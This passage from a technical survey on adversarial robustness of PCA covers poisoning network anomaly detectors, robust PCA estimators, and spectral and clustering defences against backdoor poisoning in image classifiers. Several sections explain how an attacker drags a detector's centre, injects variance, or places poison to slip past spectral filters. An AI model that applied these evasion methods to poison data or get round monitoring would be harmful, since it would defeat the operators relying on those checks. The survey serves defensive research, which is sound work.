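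No efficient exact method is known for finding this direction, so PCA-GRID searches for it. It starts with a candidate direction and takes each coordinate axis in turn. In the plane containing the candidate and that axis, it tries a grid of angles and keeps the best. It then repeats the process with a narrower range of angles around the current candidate. Once it has found a direction, it removes the data's component along that direction and looks for the next one. With 54 links, four directions, ten rounds and 21 angles, the search computes the MAD about 45,000 times, which is little work for a computer.

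The new directions also required a new alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that distances from the normal subspace follow a normal distribution, but large distances were more common in the Abilene data than this assumption implies. With the PCA-GRID subspace, the old threshold would have raised too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. If the operator accepts one false alarm in a thousand, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean under a normal distribution and 4.4 under a Laplace distribution. ANTIDOTE uses the median and the MAD to fit the Laplace distribution, so that an attacker cannot easily raise the threshold with a few very large values.

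Rubinstein and colleagues report that, on nearly all the routes, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA on clean data and much better under attack. Nelson (2010) reports in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that adding 10 per cent chaff made the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms much worse for PCA but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) add in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that ANTIDOTE raised far fewer false alarms than PCA under attack.

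Part of the improvement may come from how the two methods' subspaces are oriented. Even on clean data, PCA's normal subspace nearly contained the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, so an attacker could have hidden a flood on them without sending any chaff. PCA-GRID's normal subspace was far from these routes. Both methods left traffic that enters and leaves the network at Washington somewhat exposed.

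The chaff in these tests was designed to defeat PCA. An adaptive attacker would place her records differently, because the MAD depends on how many records are far out, not how far out they are. Suppose that 10 per cent of all records in the 400-dimensional example are forged. Each has a value of 1.7 or −1.7 on the second axis, zero on the first, and ordinary random values on the rest, so its length is typical. These records are too close to the centre to turn PCA's top direction. But they reduce the MAD along the first axis to 1.75, because their value there is zero. In a direction about 45 degrees away, they lie just beyond the median distance and the MAD is 1.79, so the direction with the largest MAD turns by about 45 degrees. This happens only within a range of about 3 degrees, which a coarse search might miss. Even so, a defence against a few distant records can be weaker than ordinary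 PCA against many nearby ones.

### How fast can an attacker drag the centre?

Weekly retraining lets the detector adapt, but it also discards all data older than a week. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies how discarding old data helps an attacker who injects records. The detector in the paper is simpler than PCA. It computes the mean c of the records it has accepted, raises an alarm about any new record more than a distance r from c, and updates the mean after each accepted record.

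The attacker wants the detector to accept a target record that now lies far outside this radius. In each step she sends a record that lies on the line from the centre to the target, at distance r from the centre. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves towards the target. The accepted region moves with the centre, so she can place her next record slightly closer to the target.

If the detector keeps every record, each one has less influence than the last. When it holds n records, the next moves the centre by about r/n. Starting from n₀ honest records, the attacker moves the centre D radii by adding about

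$$n_0\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

records. With 1,000 honest records at the start, she needs about 19,000 to move the centre three radii, and 22 million to move it ten. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential growth in 2006, and it seemed to be good news for defenders. But a detector that never forgets hardly responds to honest changes either.

A detector with a fixed window gives the thousandth forged record as much influence as the first. Under one rule that Kloft and Laskov consider, the detector keeps the number of records at n by subtracting the current mean from the sum of the records each time it adds a new one. Every forged record then moves the centre by r/n, where r is the radius, so the attacker needs nD records to move it D radii. With n = 1,000, that is 3,000 records for three radii and 10,000 for ten. If the detector drops its oldest record instead, three radii take only about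 1,700, because at first each forged record replaces an honest one that kept the centre near its original position.

These counts assume that the attacker sends all the traffic while the attack lasts. If honest records keep arriving, they pull the centre back towards its starting point, more strongly the farther it has moved. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic, and the detector removes old data according to the first rule. The two forces balance when the centre has moved

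$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii on average. With 10 per cent of the traffic she can move the centre only about a ninth of a radius, no matter how long she continues. To move it three radii she needs 75 per cent. A limit on how much traffic one sender can contribute may therefore protect the detector better than a longer memory.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all the honest records. As the centre moves, some honest records fall outside the radius. If the detector then leaves them out of the mean, they no longer hold the centre back. Honest records outside the radius also cause false alarms, which could alert the operator. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a version in which the attacker may not push the false alarm rate above a fixed level. They tested their limits on real web traffic and real attack programs, and the results closely matched the theory.

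### Slow poisoning of a neural network

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried slow poisoning on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal data can serve as a detector that raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The PCA detector similarly compares a measurement with its simplified version.

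The study concerns industrial plants, where an attacker might make a full water tank appear nearly empty so that it overflows. The attacker has replaced or reprogrammed a sensor. She knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains, but it retrains only on data that did not raise an alarm. One of the study's two algorithms moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards those of the planned attack. The other works backwards through the network's training to calculate which readings would make it accept the attack.

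Both algorithms succeeded on artificial data, but only for a few kinds and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used set of recordings from a water-treatment test plant, the detector still caught all ten attacks relevant to the study. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that such detectors are more robust to poisoning than neural networks for images or malware.

It is not clear how much of this robustness comes from the autoencoder. An autoencoder that uses only linear steps and minimises squared error finds the same subspace as PCA, so replacing PCA with an autoencoder does not by itself defeat variance injection. The attacker on the backbone network could raise the traffic on every link along her route together, whereas the readings from a single falsified sensor have to be consistent with the true readings from the sensors around it. In a water plant, the level in a tank follows from the flow through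 pumps and valves, which the attacker there does not control. She also had to avoid causing alarms on ordinary data. Two attack algorithms failed, but a better one might succeed.

### Changing the whole dataset

Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, study a perturbation attack in which the attacker can alter every value in the dataset. Her only limit is that the squares of her changes must sum to at most η², where η is her budget. She wants to maximise the largest angle between the original principal subspace and the new one.

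Li and colleagues find the best attack for every budget. It depends on the singular values of the data, which for centred data are the square roots of the sums of squares along the principal directions. If σₖ belongs to the last direction kept and σₖ₊₁ to the first one dropped, the attacker can turn the subspace by 90 degrees once

$$\eta\ge\frac{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}{\sqrt2}$$

The attacker splits her budget equally between shrinking the data along the last direction PCA keeps and stretching them along the first direction it drops, until the data extend equally far along both.

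In the opening example, the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The attacker shrinks every record's first coordinate by a quarter and stretches its second by half, which makes both standard deviations 1.5. Shrinking the first or stretching the second any further makes the second axis the top direction. A record at (2, 1) moves to (1.5, 1.5), and an average record, which has length 20, moves by about 0.7. The squares of all these changes add up to 50,000. When the attacker could only inject records, their squared lengths had to add up to 300,000. The total is therefore a sixth as large when she can alter the data, but she has to change all 100,000 records instead of adding 751.

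Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who can only add multiples of a single vector to the records. She can still alter or insert a single record, or delete a feature. Her change must now be as large as the whole gap, σₖ − σₖ₊₁, because she can no longer shrink one direction and stretch another separately. In the example, she leaves the first coordinate alone and doubles the second, which requires a total change of 100,000.

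If the data lie exactly in a subspace of k dimensions, and PCA keeps all k, there is no variance outside it and σₖ₊₁ is zero. The best single-pattern attack then turns the subspace by

$$\theta=\arcsin\frac{\eta}{\sigma_k}$$

for any budget up to σₖ. With half that budget the attacker achieves 30 degrees. Li and colleagues compared their attacks with random changes of the same size on small artificial datasets. The best of 100,000 random attempts at each budget still turned the subspace less than the calculated attack. An earlier method that adds one forged record also did worse, as one would expect from an attacker with less freedom.

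Li and colleagues then tested the attack's effect on predictions, using measurements of 60 petrol samples at 401 wavelengths of light to predict each sample's octane rating. Ordinary regression is unreliable with so many closely related features and so few samples, so chemists often reduce the data with PCA first and fit the regression to the result. The team kept four principal directions and attacked the measurements without changing the octane ratings. The predictions got steadily worse as the attacker's budget grew, then sharply worse when it reached 1/√2 times the gap between the fourth and fifth singular values. At that budget, the theory allows the attacker to turn the subspace by 90 degrees.

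## Can principal components be estimated when some records are forged?

An analyst can find directions that capture most of the variance in the genuine records even when an attacker who knows the method has forged a small share of the data. The proofs assume that this variance does not depend on a few records, and they give stronger guarantees for the amount of variance captured than for the directions themselves.

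Much of the literature on "robust PCA" concerns entry corruption, in which scattered individual values are wrong. A method built for that problem can fail when one whole record is forged.

### Scattered wrong values

If honest records lie in a subspace of low dimension, the table that holds them has low rank, which means that every row combines the same few patterns. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, treat the observed table M as the sum of a low-rank table L and a table S that is zero except in the wrong cells. Their method, principal component pursuit, solves

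$$\min_{L,S}\;\|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{with}\quad L+S=M$$

Here ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, which is small when few directions account for the table, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. For an n × n table, λ = 1/√n works without tuning.

Suppose that every cell of a 100 by 100 table should be 1, but one is 11. If S takes the extra 10, L adds 100 to the objective and S adds 0.1 × 10 = 1, for a total of 101. If L keeps the wrong value, the total is 110. Minimizing the objective therefore puts the error in S, whatever its size.

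The method cannot work on every table. If M has a single non-zero cell, it is both low-rank and sparse, and nothing in the data shows whether that cell belongs to L or S. Candès and colleagues exclude such cases with an incoherence condition. If U and V hold the r left and right singular vectors of L, then for every row i and column j

$$\|U^{\top}e_i\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|V^{\top}e_j\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{n}$$

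where eᵢ picks out the i-th row or column. The left sides measure how much of the pattern depends on one row or column. They average r/n, so μ limits how far any of them may exceed the average. A further condition limits the individual entries of UV^⊤.

The wrong cells must also lie at random positions, although their values can be anything. Under these conditions the method almost certainly recovers L and S exactly, even if a constant share of the cells is wrong and the rank grows almost in proportion to n.

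An attacker who alters cells would not choose them at random. Candès and colleagues describe an earlier result, by Chandrasekaran and others, that holds wherever the errors are but allows far fewer of them. In a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, one underlying pattern and μ = 1, it allows at most eight wrong cells in any column.

Random positions are also unrealistic for one of the method's main uses, which is to separate moving objects from a fixed background in surveillance video. People and vehicles cover connected patches of each frame, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis*. They make no assumption about where the errors lie, and they replace the cost |x| of an error x with

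$$\frac{(a+1)\,|x|}{a+|x|}$$

which never exceeds a + 1. With a = 1, an error of 100 costs 1.98 instead of 100. They apply the same formula to the singular values of L. In tests that included a real video, they report higher accuracy than with the original method. But their problem can have solutions that are only locally optimal, and they do not prove that their algorithm converges.

### A whole false row

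Suppose that every cell in the table of ones is correct except for one forged row, which alternates between 0 and 2. The forged row differs from the honest rows by 1 in each of its 100 cells, so moving the difference to S adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the objective, for a total of 110. Leaving the forged row in L gives a total of about 109.95. Principal component pursuit minimises this total, so it does not return the correct separation. Larger deviations in the forged row don't change this, because both totals grow at nearly the same rate.

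Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, charge for whole rows instead:

$$\min_{L,C}\;\|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_i\|C_i\|\quad\text{with}\quad L+C=M$$

Here ‖Cᵢ‖ is the ordinary length of row i of C. The forged row differs from the honest ones by a vector of length 10. For a single forged row λ can be 3/7, so moving the difference to C gives a total of 104.3, well below 109.95. The false records are the ones whose rows in C are non-zero.

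If the honest records lie exactly in a subspace of r dimensions, Outlier Pursuit recovers this subspace and identifies every forged record outside it, provided that

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\le\frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

With μ = 1, the contamination fraction ε can be up to 6.9 per cent for one direction and 1.8 per cent for four. The condition on μ now applies to the records but not the features. If one of 100 honest records holds 5 per cent of the total sum of squares along a single direction, μ is at least 5 and the limit on ε falls to at most 1.5 per cent.

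No algorithm can recover the subspace in every such case once ε reaches 1/(r + 1). Suppose the honest records are split into r equal groups, each on one of r perpendicular lines, and the attacker adds a group of the same size on another line. Any r of the r + 1 groups could then be the honest ones.

This example depends on honest records that are bunched on a few lines. If they are well spread within their subspace, a rival subspace can contain only a few of them, so the attacker has to supply almost all the records in it. Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, show that the required ratio of honest to forged records then need not grow with r. But the method that achieves this searches for the subspace containing the most records, which takes far too long in general. They expect any fast method to need a ratio proportional to r in the worst case.

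With r = 4 and μ = 1, Outlier Pursuit's guarantee requires about 54 honest records for each forged one. Maunu and Lerman propose two practical methods that bring this number much closer to four. One repeatedly draws a few records and checks whether the subspace through them contains many others, but even slight noise can disrupt it.

*Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, 2017) gives a faster method, which takes little more time than ordinary PCA. It alternates between running PCA and removing records that lie well outside the resulting subspace or have unusually large values along a principal direction. The first test catches short forged records, which barely affect the principal directions, and the second catches long ones, which pull a direction towards themselves. The method's guarantee tolerates fewer forged records than Outlier Pursuit's,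 requiring 511 honest records per forged one in the same case.

Both guarantees are much weaker when honest records lie near a subspace rather than exactly in it. In the variance-injection example, 100,000 honest records had a variance of 4 along one of 400 axes and 1 along the others. If the other 399 axes count as noise, the square root of the sum of squares is about 6,300 for the noise and 632 for the signal. The error bound is about 20 million for Outlier Pursuit and 380,000 for the thresholding method, so neither guarantee is useful here.

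### When every honest record looks odd

In *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010) designed HR-PCA for data with noise in every direction and about as many features as records. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the signal has a standard deviation of 5 along one direction. An honest record is about 100 units long but typically extends only about 5 units along the signal's direction, so the record is nearly perpendicular to that direction.

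Many older methods fail on such data because they remove honest records before forged ones. They measure how far each record lies from the rest in the direction that makes it look most extreme. An honest record looks most extreme roughly along its own direction, where it lies 100 units out and nearly all the others lie within 3. An attacker can place forged records only 20 units out along a shared direction, where they look much less extreme. Seven forged records for every 100 honest ones are enough to replace PCA's top direction. In simulations, the older methods sometimes did worse than ordinary PCA.

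HR-PCA runs PCA and saves the directions as a candidate. It then removes a record at random, favouring those with a large influence on the directions, and repeats the process. Finally, it compares all the candidates using a variance estimate that resists extreme values. Random removal makes it very likely that at least one candidate is good, even though any single removal may discard a genuine record.

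The result is a breakdown point of 50 per cent, compared with zero for ordinary PCA. Breakdown usually means that an estimate can be arbitrarily far off, which is impossible here because two directions are never more than 90 degrees apart. Xu and colleagues instead measure the share of the signal's variance that the chosen directions capture. For a single direction, this share is the squared cosine of its angle to the true one, so an error of 30 degrees leaves 75 per cent. When the fraction of forged records is below the breakdown point, the share stays above some positive bound as the dataset grows.

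That bound depends on the tails of the honest data. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 10 per cent of values account for 44 per cent of the variance, so a method that removes them also removes much of the variance it is trying to measure. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that, even without noise, a single forged record prevents HR-PCA from recovering the exact subspace.

### Filtering, step by step

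Newer methods with stronger guarantees use filtering, in which they find a direction with suspicious variance and remove the records responsible. In *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) describe a simple filter and then make it faster.

The attacker now adds 1,000 records to the same 100,000 honest ones, placing them just over 17.3 units out along the second axis, half on each side. PCA then picks that axis, where the variance appears to be 3.96.

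The filter scores each record by the square of its value along this direction. The forged records all score about 300. If the honest data are normal, their scores average 1, and the highest of the 100,000 is around 20.

Next, the filter estimates how much of the variance is real. It leaves out the highest 3 per cent of scores, which is three times the assumed contamination fraction, and divides the sum of the rest by the total number of records. The result is about 0.85. Leaving out the top scores would lower the estimate for honest data too, but by far too little to explain the difference between 3.96 and 0.85.

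The filter therefore draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, and removes every record in the top 3 per cent that scores above it. In this example, the first draw removes all the forged records, along with about 50 honest ones on average.

The filter then runs PCA again. The top direction is now the first axis, with a variance of 4, and the estimate without the highest scores is 3.2. Trimming untampered normal data produces a gap of this size, so the filter stops and returns the first axis.

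The filter uses a random threshold because an attacker could place her records just below a fixed one. With a random threshold, a record's chance of removal is proportional to its score. As long as the forged records account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more forged records than honest ones on average.

An adaptive attacker can instead make her records look ordinary. If she keeps her 1,000 records within three standard deviations of the centre along the direction she uses, they can tilt PCA's top direction by only about 2 degrees.

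### Variance that may be real

The same steps are simpler when the goal is a robust mean. If the analyst knows that honest data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, a variance of 4 in some direction is evidence of forgery. In PCA she is looking for directions of large variance, and she does not know in advance how large the honest variance should be.

The proofs handle this with an assumption called stability. Honest data with covariance matrix Σ are stable if deleting any share of up to ε of the records leaves the variance almost unchanged in every direction v:

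$$(1-\gamma)\,v^{\top}\Sigma v\;\le\;\text{variance along }v\text{ after the deletion}\;\le\;(1+\gamma)\,v^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The variance is more sensitive to deletions than the mean. Removing the most extreme 1 per cent of values from a normal distribution lowers its variance by 7.5 per cent, while removing the highest 1 per cent shifts its mean by less than 3 per cent of a standard deviation.

Stability also explains why the filter can stop safely. Forged records can add any amount of variance, but deleting a few honest records cannot greatly reduce the variance along the true top direction. So if PCA returns a different direction, and nearly all the variance along it comes from honest records, that direction must be almost as good as the true one.

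The assumption excludes some honest datasets. Suppose the 1,000 records on the second axis are a rare but genuine group, such as people from two small populations in a genetic study. The table is the same as before, so the filter removes them. Deleting this 1 per cent would cut the variance along the second axis by three quarters, so these data are not stable. The analyst needs to look at the removed records before discarding them, as with the small groups that trimmed clustering removes.

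### What the guarantees are worth

Under the strong contamination model, the filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues returns a direction u that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, satisfies

$$u^{\top}\Sigma u\ge\big(1-C\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)\,\lambda_1$$

where λ₁ is the largest honest variance and C is a constant. The honest data must be sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are about as light as those of a normal distribution. The method needs on the order of d/ε² records for d features and runs in time proportional to nd/ε², apart from logarithms.

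Jambulapati, Li and Tian had found a fast algorithm in 2020, but with a weaker guarantee. As Diakonikolas and colleagues report, the lost share of the variance can be as large as a constant times

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\log d}$$

With ε = 1 per cent, 400 features and both constants set to 1, this loss is 53 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the newer method. The 2020 algorithm takes at least on the order of nd/ε^4.5 steps. It needs the m-th largest variance to be clearly below the largest for some m, and it slows down as m grows. Slower algorithms, which take on the order of nd² steps, had already reached the smaller loss.

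The extra speed matters mainly for data with very many features. At ε = 1 per cent, 1/ε² is 10,000, so with only 400 features, a method that takes nd² steps could be faster than one that takes nd/ε², depending on the constants. The guarantee also requires about four million records in this case, ignoring constants, and the example has only 101,000. The analyst could assume a contamination fraction of 6.3 per cent, for which 100,000 records are about enough, but the guaranteed share of the variance would then fall to about 83 per cent, again with a constant of 1.

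The simple filter can be slow because an attacker can spread forged records over many directions. In 10,000 dimensions, 31 forged records are enough to take over one direction, and 1,000 can take over 32. The filter might then have to run PCA at least 32 times. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead score the records along a random mixture of all the high-variance directions. To get this mixture, they repeatedly multiply a random vector by the covariance matrix of the remaining records. If one axis has a variance of 3.96 and another has 1, ten multiplications increase the vector's component along the first axis almost a million times relative to its component along the second. If two axes have nearly equal variances, both stay in the mixture, so the attacker cannot hide a group of records by placing it at right angles to the direction being inspected.

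The same idea leads to a version that reads each record only once. It stores the filters' directions and thresholds instead of the data. For 10,000 features and ε = 1 per cent, it stores on the order of a million numbers, while earlier methods needed at least a trillion.

All these guarantees are about how much variance the estimated direction captures. If the honest data has variance 4 along its first principal direction and 3.9 along its second, the second captures 97.5 per cent of the maximum, so either direction satisfies a guarantee that allows a 5 per cent loss. An attacker can therefore still swap the two. This does little harm if the analyst only wants to compress the data, but it could mislead her if she interprets the top direction as the main cause of the variation.

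### From one direction to several

Most uses of PCA need more than one direction. An analyst can find the others by deflation, as PCA-GRID does, which means removing the data's component along the first direction and running the same method on what is left. Earlier analyses of deflation required clear gaps between the variances, because an error in one direction affects all the later ones.

*Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* (Jambulapati, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) proves that deflation needs no gaps to guarantee captured variance. If each step captures at least 95 per cent of the largest variance still available, the k directions together capture at least 95 per cent of the best possible total. After i − 1 directions have been removed, the remaining space still contains a direction whose variance is at least the i-th largest in the original data. The i-th step therefore captures at least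 95 per cent of that variance, and summing over the steps gives the result. With the robust filter, deflation takes about k times as long to find k directions as to find one.

The directions can still be badly wrong. Suppose the variances along three axes are 100, 1 and 0, and the analyst wants two directions. Her first estimate is 6 degrees off, tilted from the first axis towards the third. After she removes that direction, the largest remaining variance is 1.09, in a direction 6 degrees from the third axis, compared with 1 along the second. She therefore picks that direction next, and her result includes the axis with no variance and misses the second completely, though it still captures 100 of the possible 101 units of variance. Jambulapati and colleagues study deflation when the aim is to avoid directions whose variance falls short of the k-th largest by more than a chosen relative gap.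 They show that it preserves accuracy only if the error allowed, multiplied by the square of the ratio between the largest variance and the k-th, is no more than the square of that gap.

### Sparse directions and forged blocks

An attacker can hide a distant record by spreading its displacement over hundreds of features. If the analyst considers only directions that give equal weight to four features, a record 20 units out along such a direction must have a value of 10 or −10 on each of the four features, which is easy to notice. This is one advantage of sparse PCA, which looks for directions that depend on at most k features.

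Finding the best sparse direction is computationally hard, so robust methods solve an easier version of the problem. For data with d features and directions that use only k of them, the standard approach takes at least on the order of d⁴ steps. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) reduces this to about d² when k is much smaller than d. For 10,000 features, the count falls from 10¹⁶ to 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. If any direction with k features has a variance above 2, the routine detects this and returns either a slightly less sparse direction or a solution to the easier problem, with a value of at least 1. A filter can use this output to score records. Iakovidis and Pensia apply the routine to robust estimation of sparse means, but have not yet shown that it recovers sparse principal directions from forged data. They also found that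 earlier work on sparse means had misapplied a standard inequality to general sub-Gaussian data, and gave a valid proof.

Ivkov and Schramm (2026), in *Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models*, consider a square table that relates n items to one another, such as the similarity between pairs of users. The honest table is one pattern, or spike, of strength λ, plus normally distributed noise. The attacker controls a share ε of the items and can change only the entries whose row and column both belong to her items, so she has less power than someone who can forge whole rows. Even so, she can pull the top principal component towards a single item by placing one huge value on the diagonal.

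Their algorithm computes eigenvectors, sorts their entries and sets suspicious parts of the table to zero. The squared cosine between its answer and the top direction of the honest table is at least

$$1-C\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\lambda+1/\lambda}{\lambda+1/\lambda-2}\right)^{3}$$

where C also depends on the pattern. The last factor is about 4 for a strength of 5, 125 for a strength of 2, and more than ten million for a strength of 1.1. PCA cannot detect the pattern below a strength of 1 even in clean data, and the guarantee disappears well before that point. Ivkov and Schramm call the algorithm practical, but its running time is proportional to εn⁴. With 10,000 items and ε = 1 per cent, that is on the order of 10¹⁴ steps.

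### Small changes to every record

A filter has no correct records to keep if every record is slightly wrong. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan, 2020) studies an attacker who can change every feature of every record by up to δ. Rounding numbers to save memory can cause the same kind of error.

For a single direction v of length 1, the damage depends on κ, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A direction that gives equal weight to four features has κ = 2, and one that does so for 400 has κ = 20. The squared error is roughly

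$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}\,\kappa\,\delta$$

With variances of 4 and 1 and δ = 0.05, this upper limit on the error is 0.07 for the four features and 0.67 for the 400, ignoring constant factors, on a scale where 2 means a right angle. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower limit for every covariance matrix, over a wide range of δ, so more data or a better algorithm would not reduce the error much.

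### Choosing ε and testing on real data

Most of these methods require the analyst to choose a contamination fraction in advance. Outlier Pursuit needs only an upper bound on the number of forged records, and the filter takes ε as an input. The guarantees no longer apply if the true share exceeds the chosen value, and they weaken if she chooses a high value to be safe. Raising ε from 1 to 5 per cent increases the filter's possible loss from about 5 to about 15 per cent of the top variance, and it puts larger groups of honest records at risk of removal.

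Heavy tails increase the loss as well. Jambulapati and colleagues adapt the filter to data whose p-th moments are bounded relative to their variance, for an even p of at least 4. The lost share is then proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{\,1-2/p}$$

With p = 4 and ε = 1 per cent, this is 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for sub-Gaussian data. The Abilene traffic had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an analyst should check the tails of her data before assuming they are light.

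Tests on video show that robust PCA can be useful, but they involve scattered errors, not forged records. The test of PCA-GRID on Abilene used real traffic with chaff, but PCA-GRID has no guarantee like the filter's. In 2019 Maunu and Lerman called the usual model, in which honest records lie near a subspace, "rather artificial" and asked for more work on real data, which they described as messier.

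## Can clustering and PCA be trusted to find poisoned training data?

Engineers also use clustering and PCA to search for poisoned records in classifiers' training data. Both methods find most of the poisoned records in some well-known attacks, but they often fail when few records are poisoned or when the attacker has planned for this kind of filtering.

In these attacks, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that contain a mark of her choosing, called the trigger, and have the label she wants. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary inputs but gives her label to inputs with the trigger.

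### Two filters from 2018

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor in a network that reads traffic signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them to its training data, labelled as speed limits. They reasoned that the network recognises real speed limit signs by the features of those signs, but recognises the mislabelled ones by the stop sign and the note. This difference should show in the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before its answer.

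Chen and colleagues' filter, activation clustering, trains a network on the untrusted data and records these activations for every training example. For each label separately, it then reduces the activations to 10 dimensions and uses k-means to split them into two clusters. The reduction uses independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that worked better than PCA here.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the filter still has to determine whether one of them is suspect. In the most reliable test, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the network classifies most of the examples labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are poison.

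Chen and colleagues also tried two quicker tests. One looks for an unusually small cluster, but some clean classes split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30 per cent poison split 29 to 71. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly two clusters separate. For the warning signs, the score was 0.09 both with and without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later found many clean sets of images with higher silhouette scores than sets that contained backdoor samples.

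On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw images. On traffic signs and film reviews, the separation was perfect.

In the same month, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published a filter based on PCA. It also trains a network on the untrusted data and looks at each label separately. If R(x) is the network's internal representation of example x, R̄ is the average for that label and v is the top principal direction, each example gets the score

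$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The filter removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and the defender trains a new network on the rest. Filters for robust PCA score records in the same way, but repeat the scoring and removal until no suspicious variance remains.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger as small as one pixel. In the worst run, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to 2.0 per cent of triggered images, against 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. The defender does not know which class is under attack, so the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes to catch 250. Removing them barely affected accuracy on clean images.

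### How far apart the poison has to be

Both filters assume that poisoned and genuine examples separate in the network's internal representation. Tran and colleagues give a condition under which their score is certain to work. Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the genuine and poisoned examples, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The filter can separate them if

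$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The filter is guaranteed to work only if the means are at least 11σ apart at 5 per cent poison, or 24.5σ apart at 1 per cent. It may still work at smaller distances. Raw pixels vary too much for the method to work on them. Training helps the defender because the trigger strongly predicts the label, so the network learns to amplify it.

Some attacks leave much less separation between poisoned and clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which 100 of the 800 images in the target class were poisoned. The researchers specified the target class for the spectral filter and set it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned.

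### Poison in the covariance

PCA finds the direction with the most variance, which need not be the direction that separates poisoned examples from genuine ones. Suppose a class has 5,000 genuine examples whose representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The attacker adds 250 examples that look the same along the first axis but are centred 10 units away along the second. They raise the variance along the second axis from 1 to about 5.5, far below the 100 along the first. The filter therefore scores every example along the first axis, and the 375 it removes include only about 18 poisoned ones, as many as random removal would. This attack succeeds if the variance along the attacker's direction stays below the variance along the first axis, whereas the attacker on a network monitor had to give her direction the most variance.

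The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If the defender knew the covariance of the genuine examples, whitening with it would leave the first axis with a variance of 1 and the second with 5.5, and PCA would pick the second. But she has only the mixed data, in which the poison inflates the variance along its own direction. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data shrinks that direction to match the others. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, PCA then can't distinguish any direction from the rest.

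Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, solve this problem with a robust estimate of the covariance. Their method first reduces the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the genuine examples with a robust filter and whitens all the data with them. If h is a whitened example and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, the score is

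$$\tau=\frac{h^{\top}Q\,h}{\operatorname{Tr}Q}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Q=\exp\left(\frac{4(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

This gives the direction with the most variance about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1, and directions with variances in between get intermediate weights. An attacker who uses several triggers spreads her examples over several directions, so a score based on one direction would miss many of those examples.

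With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the method found none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance and 124 after whitening with the robust one. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images on which the backdoor still worked after each defence. In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image carries one of the pixels and each triggered test image carries all of them.

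| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
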